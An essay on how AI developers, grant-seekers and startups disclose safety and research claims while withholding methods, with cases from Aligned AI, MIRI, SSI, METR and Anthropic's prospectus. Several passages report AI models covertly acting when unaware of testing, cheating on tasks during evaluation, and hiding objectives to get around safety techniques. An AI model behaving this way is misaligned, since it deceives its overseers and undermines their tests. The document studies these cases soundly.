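# How AI developers describe their work to funders and reviewers without letting others replicate it

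## What reviewers need to know and what copying requires

AI developers often ask other people to rely on work that those people cannot reproduce. When a company applies for a grant, raises capital, submits a paper or releases a model, it describes what its system does and how it performed in tests. It usually leaves out some of the enabling detail, meaning the information that would let a competent outsider reproduce the result or build the system. Developers give commercial, security and legal reasons for the omission. The omission causes the most difficulty when the description includes a safety claim, which is a statement that a system is safe enough, below some danger threshold or adequately protected, rather than just a test score. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the claim while knowing less than the developer. Versions of this problem have come up in grant-making, share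 offerings, journal review, public safety reporting, research on dangerous pathogens, export control and cryptography.

A short paper from Aligned AI, a startup in Oxford, shows the problem on a small scale. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports progress on goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In the training levels of CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and gave the agents no further reward. An agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, hardly better than the 55.50% achieved by a crude policy of randomly moving and jumping to the right. An agent using the company's own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation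 (ACE), got it in 71.70%.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the game, the amount of training, the comparison agents and the scoring, and they outline ACE. The agent explores 50 of the new levels, compares its saved images with those from training, and produces two candidate goals. A person then looks at two pictures and picks the right one. The researchers do not explain how ACE gets from the images to the candidates, beyond calling the algorithm "proprietary". They conclude that ACE "could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation".

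CoinRun is public, so readers can check a fair amount of this. They can train the standard agent, run the crude policy and see whether the scores are near 59% and 55%. But they have to take the most important figure, 71.70%, on trust, and the conclusion even more so.

### Seeing, judging and copying

Someone reading such a paper may want to confirm that the result is real, judge whether it supports the conclusion, or reproduce it. Confirming that the result is real can require very little information. A sceptic with remote access to the trained ACE agent and a fresh set of levels could count the coins without learning anything about how the company trained it. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything more about why. An ordinary test score, however, needs to be reported with its test conditions. In its guidance on outside evaluations,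 OpenAI asks that reports describe a score as performance under the given test setup and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do, when performance is still improving with a larger budget.

In the ACE case, the conclusion was harder to judge because the missing method bore directly on it. Two years later, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gave the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, and marked the method "patent pending" in a footnote. ACE trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples. It then finds the new, unlabelled examples on which the classifiers disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently there, so that each learns a different concept. This requires an assumption about how often the concepts imply different labels in the new data. The method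 performed poorly when the researchers assumed a rate of at least one half and the true rate was lower. The paper lists this sensitivity as one of two "fundamental limitations". The other is that the classifiers may learn to disagree about an irrelevant feature and miss the intended concept.

The 2025 experiments used image and text classifiers, not the game-playing agent, and the 2023 version of ACE may have differed in its details. Still, both of ACE's limitations bear directly on the claim that it "could scale to a full solution", because they concern whether it would carry over to new settings. A reader in 2023 could see neither. Reviewers would have needed the formula to see them, and a competitor would have needed the same formula to build ACE.

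Reviewers often need different information from what a rival would need to copy the work. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the stealth of a top human on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Much of what the reviewers lacked would not have helped a rival train a model like Gemini: a definition of "severe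 harm", a statement of whether "the model" included its tools and memory, and an account of which employees would use it and under what oversight.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a case where readers could see the limits of a training result from one extra measurement, without needing the training recipe. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had trained a model to take fewer covert actions, and it took fewer in standard tests. When the experimenters suppressed the model's awareness that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions was substantially higher. The drop under test conditions was real, but it could not by itself establish a lasting drop in ordinary use.

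Some information falls between these cases and helps both reviewers and copyists, in proportions that depend on how much detail the developer gives. A single fact about training may help reviewers while revealing almost nothing about how to build the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was somewhat reassured about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the company had not trained against the model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning. METR (2026) reasoned that such training would pressure a model to conceal its intentions. Training data is harder to disclose safely. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), knowing what went into a model helps evaluators infer which dangerous abilities it may have picked up, but a full breakdown also risks exposing curation methods that competitors could replicate.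 A developer who says it cannot give reviewers evidence without revealing how to copy its work may therefore be right about some claims but not others.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers give three kinds of reasons for withholding details. The first is information hazard, the risk that arises when true information spreads, such as a description of how to get past a model's safeguards. Dual-use research raises the same concern because it has legitimate purposes but yields results that someone could also use to cause harm. The second and most obvious reason is commercial advantage. A method that rivals lack is worth money, and the law protects a trade secret only as long as its owner keeps it secret. The third is legal restriction. Export controls, privacy law or a contract can prevent a developer from disclosing information even if it wants to.

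A single omission can serve several purposes. Suppose a developer leaves out the dataset it used for safety training. Publishing it could let competitors copy how the developer chose the examples and let attackers study them for gaps. It would also break a contract if the developer had licensed some of the text under a confidentiality clause. All three reasons would be true, and the developer could cite whichever one its audience finds most respectable. Outsiders could not tell from the omission which reason was decisive.

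A developer's reason for withholding details matters because different reasons stop applying at different times. A commercial reason weakens once rivals catch up or a patent protects the method. A legal one may end with a licence or a change in the rules, while a hazard lasts until someone has built a defence, if anyone can. A developer that cites danger when its real concern is competition misleads its audience about when the information might come out and who could safely see it in the meantime.

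### Funders, investors, reviewers and the public

Who is asking also matters, because a public funder needs enough information to choose between proposals but may be unable to keep all of it confidential. In *Availability and Confidentiality of Information*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) discourages applicants from sending proprietary information unless it is "essential for proper evaluation". Reviewers see such material in confidence, but once NIH funds a project, members of the public can request the application. An applicant that has not already marked its secrets gets five working days to identify them and must specify the commercial harm that release would do. NIH does not honour general objections. NIH then removes the protected passages and releases the rest.

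Investors want to know whether the method works and whether anyone else can use it, so secrecy that troubles a scientist may count in the company's favour. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported the CoinRun result in Fortune along with a pending patent and the $730,000 Aligned AI had raised at a valuation of $24 million.

Reviewers are responsible for testing the developer's claim. They may be journal referees or third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that examine its models or practices and report on them. The developer may give reviewers controlled access, which means that vetted people see withheld material under an agreement. The public usually gets a reduced version. For an AI model, this is the model report, also called a system card or model card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities,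 tests and risks.

A statement that satisfies one of these audiences may alarm another, and this alone can keep a developer quiet. The finance scholars Bond and Zeng (2018) studied disclosure by people who are unsure what their audience wants to hear, and for whom silence can be safest even when they have nothing shameful to hide.

### How to read silence

Economists have a well-known argument that buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as a bad sign. Suppose that sellers' goods range in quality from 0 to 100, that every seller can prove its goods' quality at no cost, and that buyers know this. If all the sellers stay silent, buyers will pay for average quality, 50, so every seller above 50 does better by proving its quality. The average among the silent then falls to 25, so sellers above 25 also disclose, and this continues until only the worst have any reason to stay silent.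 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published versions of this "unravelling" argument in 1981. In the model in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

The argument holds only if buyers are sure that the seller has the information and disclosure costs nothing. Ronald Dye dropped the first condition in 1985. If some company managers have no news, and investors cannot tell which ones, a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Robert Verrecchia had dropped the second condition in 1983, showing that when disclosure is costly, managers with only moderately good news also withhold it. Both situations occur in AI. One developer may never have run the test, and another may have passed it but fear that the details would help a rival or an attacker.

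Developers withhold information for different reasons that look the same from outside. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that a developer may hold back information about its safeguards because publishing it could create security problems, or hold back stress-test results because they reveal weak safeguards. Even the best performers may not disclose. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which the restaurants with the very highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, to stand out from the rest. In practice unravelling is "frequently incomplete", according to *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of AI markets, and suppliers can advertise good benchmark scores while under-reporting limitations and risks.

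In an invented example, 60 of 100 developers have sound evidence for their safety claims and 40 have weak evidence. Thirty of those with sound evidence withhold it, as do 36 of those with weak evidence. Of the 66 silent developers, 30 therefore have sound evidence, or 45%. An outsider who learns that a developer is silent should lower their confidence in its evidence from 60% to 45%, not to zero as the unravelling argument implies.

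If a confidential reviewer now examines all 66, passing 90% of the sound cases and 20% of the weak ones, then on average 27 sound cases and 7.2 weak ones will pass. Without seeing any of the evidence, the outsider can then put the chance that a developer is sound at 79% (27 in 34.2) if it passed and about 9% (3 in 31.8) if it failed.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer's two pass rates, as these variations on the same 66 developers show:

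| Reviewer | Passes sound cases | Passes weak cases | Chance that a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with good access | 90% | 20% | 79% |
| Reluctant to fail a client | 90% | 60% | 56% |
| Sees too little to tell cases apart well | 70% | 40% | 59% |
| One of three hired; the developer publishes any pass | 99.9% | 49% | 63% |

The last row assumes that the three reviewers make their mistakes independently. The results also depend on how many of the sound developers withhold their evidence. If only 6 of the 60 did, 14% of the developers who withheld it would be sound, and a pass from the good reviewer would raise that to only 43%. In every version, "sound" describes the evidence, so a developer with weak evidence may still have a safe system by luck.

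Real reviewers rarely match the table's top row. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR reports an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

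Access was a constraint too. METR's main measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's frequent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. In its earlier work on GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. The public cannot assess those answers in detail because the checklist's specific language is among the redactions listed by Lucas Sato of METR.

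When a developer can block a report, a published pass is still worth 79% if the reviewer's standards hold, but outsiders who see no report can't tell a blocked failure from a review that never took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement that would avoid this problem, in which the developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions while the evaluators keep editorial control. Barrett and colleagues ask for something a developer can do alone: state that further evidence exists, explain its part in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it.

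## Grant funders and undisclosed research: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was founded in 2000 to prepare for AI that is more capable than people. In November 2018 it announced that it would stop publishing most of its research, and it kept asking donors to fund that research. *2018 Update*, by MIRI's executive director (Soares, 2018), set out the policy. MIRI would keep results internal unless it made "an explicit decision to release" them, usually because it expected publication to make AI safer.

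### MIRI's reasons and what donors were told

MIRI's main fear was that research on controlling AI might also help people build more powerful AI. It had no product to protect, and Soares gave no commercial reason. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the upper and lower bounds of a calculation, makes computing more reliable but no faster, so its inventor can publish it without worry. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, which nobody could have foreseen when the theory was new. MIRI could not tell which kind of discovery its own ideas would turn out to be, so it chose to delay publishing them.

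The other reasons concerned productivity. Researchers avoided ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing papers also took time. Soares doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas, and compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which became widely useful only after James Clerk Maxwell had condensed them into equations.

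If MIRI had only feared helping AI developers, it could have kept its results from the public and still shown them to a discreet adviser. But it also wanted to save time and avoid justifying early intuitions, which were reasons not to explain the work to anyone, including its funders. Soares accepted that donors would find it harder to know "whether our work is worth supporting" and expected MIRI to bear the full consequences.

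Donors still learned about MIRI's finances and hiring. When MIRI (2018) opened its year-end fundraiser a few days later, it forecast spending of $4.4 million to $5.5 million for 2019, up from $3.5 million in 2018 and $2.1 million in 2017, and reported about 18 months of reserves. It had hired two of the ten research staff it hoped to add over 2018 and 2019. It also pointed donors to some public work on its older research agenda.

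Funders learned only the broad themes of the undisclosed research. MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation, the process of searching for good solutions. It wanted something easier to understand and control than gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections behind modern machine learning. It was building software to test its ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. Soares also reported solving the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the question of how an AI system could trust a successor that it builds. The promised paper on the solution had not appeared a year later.

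Donors had to take on trust that the ideas were promising, that publishing them could be dangerous and that the team was making progress. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", but he conceded that even MIRI's own staff based their case for progress mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI (2018) reported that the fundraiser raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well past the first target of $500,000 but short of the second, $1.2 million.

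### Open Philanthropy's review of the open research

Secrecy does not fully explain why donors have found MIRI hard to judge. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that treats advanced AI as one of its main causes, had already struggled to do so in 2016, when it could read most of MIRI's work. It was considering a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, and it set up an unusually thorough review first.

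MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because the grant would pay for more people like them. Favouring newer staff also helped to avoid work that MIRI had done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Two of Open Philanthropy's four advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

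They found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper that its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers' discussion suggested that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce AI risks compared with other research the funder might support.

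Even so, Open Philanthropy was not confident that it fully understood the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge it, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, a lukewarm review was nearly as likely for good research as for bad, so the funder learned little from one. But a weak research group could make the same prediction. Open Philanthropy recognized this problem but found no better test to add to those it was already using.

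Some of the disagreement was about the future of AI, which MIRI could not have settled by disclosing more. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the use of large neural networks. The proofs in the five results did not show whether this would happen.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It cited uncertainty about its verdict, MIRI's early role in describing the problem of giving AI the right goals, and the value of having researchers who approached the subject differently. Part of the money compensated MIRI's staff for the time spent on the review. Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant the following year, but was unlikely to still be renewing it in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

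The fifth result was "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outside academic reviewed it. Instead, MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. MIRI thought the result more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could study a written version. Open Philanthropy later made MIRI a much larger grant, partly because it liked the published paper.

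### How donors reasoned about work they could not see

Individual donors could not commission eight academics, and many relied on other people's comparisons of charities. One annual series, which includes *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, compares each organisation's output with its budget. The series favours this over backing talented individuals because it "helps keep organisations accountable". The method is hard to apply when an organisation publishes almost nothing, as MIRI did in 2018.

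The series described a dilemma for donors. Funding anyone who claimed to have important secrets would attract charlatans, while refusing would push honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get money. Researchers might stay silent because their work was dangerous, but also because they had nothing worth publishing, enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets or were doing something they wanted to hide. A major donor could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller donors, but the series' author knew of no such arrangement at MIRI. After donating to MIRI for many years, the author stopped in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure but also because MIRI already had a large budget and reserves. The author again decided not to donate in 2019.

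One MIRI supporter replied that its papers had never been the reason to give. This donor had found most of them confusing and trusted MIRI because its leaders had reasoned well about AI risk before others took it seriously. Few outsiders had checked the research even when it was public, so secrecy reduced scrutiny less than it seemed to. MIRI had also spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a real result, so its caution was not simply a way to hide that it had nothing to show.

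That last point is good evidence that MIRI sincerely feared helping AI developers. It is much weaker evidence that the research after 2018 worked, since an organisation can sincerely worry about publishing ideas that turn out not to work. The record of its leaders' reasoning has a similar limit, because recognising a problem early takes different skills from solving it.

Another defence was that donors could judge MIRI by its public work alone and treat the rest as overhead. This would be reasonable if the public work were a fair sample, but MIRI later warned that this work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

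MIRI lost some support because of the policy. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors either disagreed with nondisclosure or felt they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI did not know how much this mattered compared with other causes, such as the low price of the cryptocurrency in which some supporters held their wealth.

### The research fails

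When MIRI announced the policy, the Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying it would at least generate data on the consequences of such a step. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was how MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

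Donors had received some warning. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but also disappointment with its concrete results. The charity comparisons gave this little weight, arguing that such self-assessments mostly reflect how much an organisation likes to sell itself. The supporter was right that an unflattering report was more believable than a glowing one, since MIRI had no obvious financial motive to announce a failure that nobody outside could have detected.

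But the episode counts against the broader idea that donors can judge secret research by judging the researchers. MIRI's researchers knew everything about the project and believed in it, and they were still wrong. MIRI reported the failure accurately, as donors had trusted it to, but by then they had already paid for the work.

By then MIRI relied heavily on one large funder. It listed about $6.4 million in support for 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, almost nine times the 2016 grant. MIRI did not indicate whether Open Philanthropy had seen any of the undisclosed research. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 but did not say how much went to the project that failed.

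### The 2025 fundraiser and a request for harmless facts

MIRI did not hold another fundraiser until December 2025. By then it had moved most of its effort from technical research to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million and gave donors a fairly detailed budget for 2026. The median forecast was about $8 million, with $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research.

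When MIRI (2025) posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with donors who compare charities, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. The reader accepted that MIRI might have to keep some projects secret, but suggested it could still report each secret project's type, the hours worked on it, whether it was still active, and its effects, if any.

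The request separated facts about the work from details that would let others replicate it. The number of hours worked would hardly help anyone build a dangerous system, though too precise a description of the type of project might reveal more. Donors could have learned from such facts how much MIRI had committed to the theory and how long it persisted, but not whether the theory was sound.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the reader was making too much of secrecy. MIRI had closed its research by default, but it published few exhaustive lists because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. In Sabien's view, donors who wanted to buy a specific, measurable product should give less to MIRI, which was mainly asking for money from donors who did not expect one.

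Another reader pointed out that other flexible charities still answered questions about which of their projects had worked and how they knew. Sabien then gave a personal view that the older public research and MIRI's 2025 book had been clear successes, and that a large research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". Sabien dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so Sabien either meant the project that Soares had written off in December 2020 and dated it loosely, or meant a later one. Sabien added that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances seemed well calibrated, but gave no figures. Donors could have checked that claim without learning any secrets if MIRI had published its forecasts at the start of each project and the outcomes at the end.

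MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. The total of $3.4 million was 57% of the target. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

The shortfall is weak evidence of what donors thought of secret research, because MIRI was now mainly asking them to fund public campaigning. MIRI had also not run a fundraiser for six years, and cryptocurrency prices were down again. The two later gifts came to about seven times what the December donors had given before matching, and a charity that can raise this much from two people has less need to explain its work to hundreds.

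### Writing and handling a sensitive proposal

An applicant who wants to be more forthcoming than MIRI can divide the material by audience. The first part is a public abstract that states the problem, the kind of result expected and why it matters, but not how the method works. MIRI's broad themes served roughly this purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, did something similar in its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It told donors that much of its research on when and how to intervene "remains non-public", and that this research had mainly supported two named programmes.

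The second part is a confidential annex for reviewers, which should be short and clearly marked. It needs to include what a reviewer would need to find a flaw: the central assumption, the strongest evidence so far and the result that would make the team give up. The team can brief reviewers orally on material too sensitive to send, as with logical induction. A briefing leaves fewer copies to leak, but gives the reviewer no text to check and makes it harder to consult anyone else.

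Funders differ in how they handle the annex. The public can request funded applications from US federal agencies generally, not just NIH, under the Freedom of Information Act. The University of Utah's *Procedures for the Submission of Proposals* requires researchers who want an agency to withhold passages to review their response with the university's sponsored projects office before sending it. This is much easier if the researcher marked the sensitive passages at the start.

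A company with an unpatented algorithm can specify the commercial harm that NIH asks about, but a nonprofit like MIRI could not. MIRI's worry is that strangers might use its ideas to build dangerous AI, so it would need some other legal ground for keeping them secret.

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has a procedure that deals more directly with dangerous research. Applicants assess the security issues in their own proposals, and the European Commission can send worrying cases to a security review that involves national experts. The Commission may then refuse to fund a project or require it to restrict or classify some of its results. This protects the public from what a project might produce. Scientific evaluators separately judge whether the method is likely to work.

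Private funders are not subject to public-records law but may have weaker security. In 2023 a prospective applicant asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety and related work, how it would protect a hazardous idea. One of its managers answered that the staff were reasonably discreet, but that the fund lacked the processes and software to be very confident of preventing leaks through gossip or hacking. The manager said that a very worried applicant should probably not use the fund to evaluate the proposal, and offered to suggest someone else, probably at Open Philanthropy.

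That answer was candid and useful, and applicants should ask for a similar one before they send anything. They need to know who will read the annex, whether those readers can forward it, and where and for how long the funder will store it. A confidentiality agreement gives an applicant some recourse after a leak, but it can't make a dangerous idea secret again.

### What a funder can assess without the method

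A track record is the easiest thing to check, and it is most useful when the new work resembles the old. MIRI's earlier papers showed that its staff could do mathematics, but they were a poor guide to whether MIRI could find a replacement for gradient descent, a much larger undertaking.

Milestones help only if a failing project would miss them. MIRI (2019) told donors that it had hired eight research staff against a goal of about ten, with a ninth due to start in February. This was true and easy to verify, but a year later its leaders gave up on their main project. A better milestone would have been solving a problem that MIRI had named in advance, with a trusted outsider confirming the solution.

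Staged payment limits the loss when a funder is wrong, but it too depends on a good test. In an invented example, a funder is considering a $3 million project with a 20% chance of being sound. It pays $500,000 first and the other $2.5 million only if the project passes a review. If the review passes 90% of sound projects and 20% of unsound ones, the funder will spend $1.35 million on average, and 53% of the projects it continues will be sound. If the review only checks hiring, and 90% of both kinds pass, average spending rises to $2.75 million and the share of sound projects stays at 20%, so the funder learns nothing from the review about which projects are sound.

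A technical adviser who sees the confidential material can test the work better. The adviser has to understand an unusual field without depending on the applicant, and such people may be scarce. Christiano knew MIRI's subject better than the funder's other advisers, but he had also collaborated with MIRI. If the applicant agrees, a funder can pair an insider like him with a competent sceptic from a neighbouring field and ask each to write an opinion before they talk.

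Without an adviser, a funder cannot tell whether the central idea is sound or whether another group has already tried it and failed. It also cannot tell whether the danger cited to justify the secrecy is real, because judging that requires seeing the idea. Even full access may leave important questions open. Soares had worked on MIRI's project and still could not say whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had executed it badly. A funder would most want to know this before paying someone else to try again.

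## Investors: Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic's prospectus

MIRI's donors paid for research that was meant to benefit everyone. An investor buys a share of the profit from an idea, and that profit may depend on nobody else having it. The seller therefore needs to keep the idea secret, even though the investor needs to find out whether it is any good.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty in a 1962 essay on how markets pay for invention. Buyers don't know what information is worth to them until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Offering a sample may not help, because the sample may reveal the whole idea. Patents help, since someone who reads a patent still needs permission to use the invention, but a company can't easily tell whether a rival is privately using its training method. A confidentiality agreement would help too, but venture capitalists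 commonly refuse to sign one before hearing a pitch.

James Anton and Dennis Yao offered a partial answer in *The Sale of Ideas* (2002). The seller reveals part of the idea, which the buyer is then free to use, and the buyer treats that part as evidence about the rest.

In an invented example, each seller has some tricks for training models more cheaply, each worth $1 million to the buyer. A strong seller has ten tricks and a weak one has four. The buyer will pay half of what it believes the undisclosed tricks are worth, so a weak seller who admits to being weak gets $2 million. If the strong seller discloses four tricks, the buyer can't tell whether it is strong, because a weak seller could disclose all four of its own, claim to have six more and collect $3 million for nothing. If the strong seller discloses five, which a weak seller can't do, the buyer knows that five remain and pays $2.5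 million.

The strong seller earns less this way than the $5 million it would have earned if the buyer could count the tricks directly. The buyer must also be able to tell a real trick from a useless one. Anton and Yao found that the seller's wealth matters too, because a seller with money can promise to compensate the buyer if the rest of the idea turns out to be worthless.

### Safe Superintelligence

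Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and advance its abilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". SSI did not say how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead of abilities.

SSI raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at $32 billion, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The data firm PitchBook put the total at $7 billion by July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The two well-known rounds account for only $3 billion of that, so outsiders know little even about the fundraising.

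Over the same two years SSI published no research, and for most of that time its website held little more than a short mission statement and a hiring page. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) describes a few interviews with Sutskever as the closest SSI came to a public product description. In one, in November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that making models larger would no longer bring the leaps of the past decade, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. When Patel pressed him on how to fix this, Sutskever said that he had views but that researchers could no longer discuss every such idea freely. He described the problem but kept his ideas for solving it to himself. Plenty of other researchers could have described the same problem, so in Anton and Yao's terms a weak seller could have disclosed as much as he did.

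The Financial Times reported that even SSI's backers had seen little of its research. They relied mainly on Sutskever's record. He had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and had then helped lead OpenAI. IT之家 attributes the valuation to his reputation. His record is far stronger than most founders' but, like MIRI's, it came from work unlike the new project.

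Venture investors do not need to think that success is likely. If SSI will be worth either $1 trillion or nothing, then paying $32 billion for the whole company breaks even at a 3.2% chance of success, ignoring the wait for a return and dilution from new shares. Nobody can confirm or refute such an estimate from a mission statement, and an investor with many similar bets may make little effort to check it.

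Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia, which both joined the 2025 round, had another reason to invest. Both sell computing hardware or access to it, and a supplier that invests in a customer can recover part of the money as sales, whether or not the research succeeds. SSI was then doing most of its computing on chips designed by Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, under a large supply agreement.

In July 2026 Nvidia announced a further investment in SSI, which it said followed close access to SSI's confidential research. Neither company disclosed the amount, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put it at about $5 billion. SSI said the money would multiply its computing power by ten within a year, and that it had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Investors had valued the company at $32 billion 15 months earlier. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia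 invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, noted that SSI still had no product and no revenue.

Nvidia's investment is the best outside evidence so far about SSI's research, because Nvidia has engineers who could judge the work. But Globes also expected SSI to return the money by buying Nvidia's processors, so the deal would appeal to Nvidia even if it had only moderate faith in the science. Nvidia was also deciding whether the work deserved more computing power, and nobody has reported that it checked whether safety was "ahead".

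In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company would release its first model within weeks. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in SSI, announced that he had access to an unnamed model and that it would be the most important release of the year. Globes reported that some backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress. SSI does not appear to have released its first model by early December.

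According to the rumours, SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after release by changing its internal settings as it reads. Experts cited by Globes thought this should make the model safer, but the article called it far from certain that SSI had built a safer model. Continued learning would complicate any safety claim. Evaluators normally test a model before release and assume that customers will use the same one. If the model changes with every document it reads, a test result from August may not describe the model in December.

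### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose much more because it wanted to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It contains the prospectus, the document buyers are supposed to base their decision on.

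Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would phrase the danger that a company's product might end civilisation. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. It warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) called these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public.

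The most useful warnings for judging a safety claim were less dramatic. Anthropic disclosed that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could therefore undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Investors should therefore put less weight on future reports of good test results, including Anthropic's own.

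Anthropic's core business plan is also "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. On safety, Mowshowitz reads the filing as accepting evaluators embedded in the company but making other steps to control the pace of development depend on the rest of the industry.

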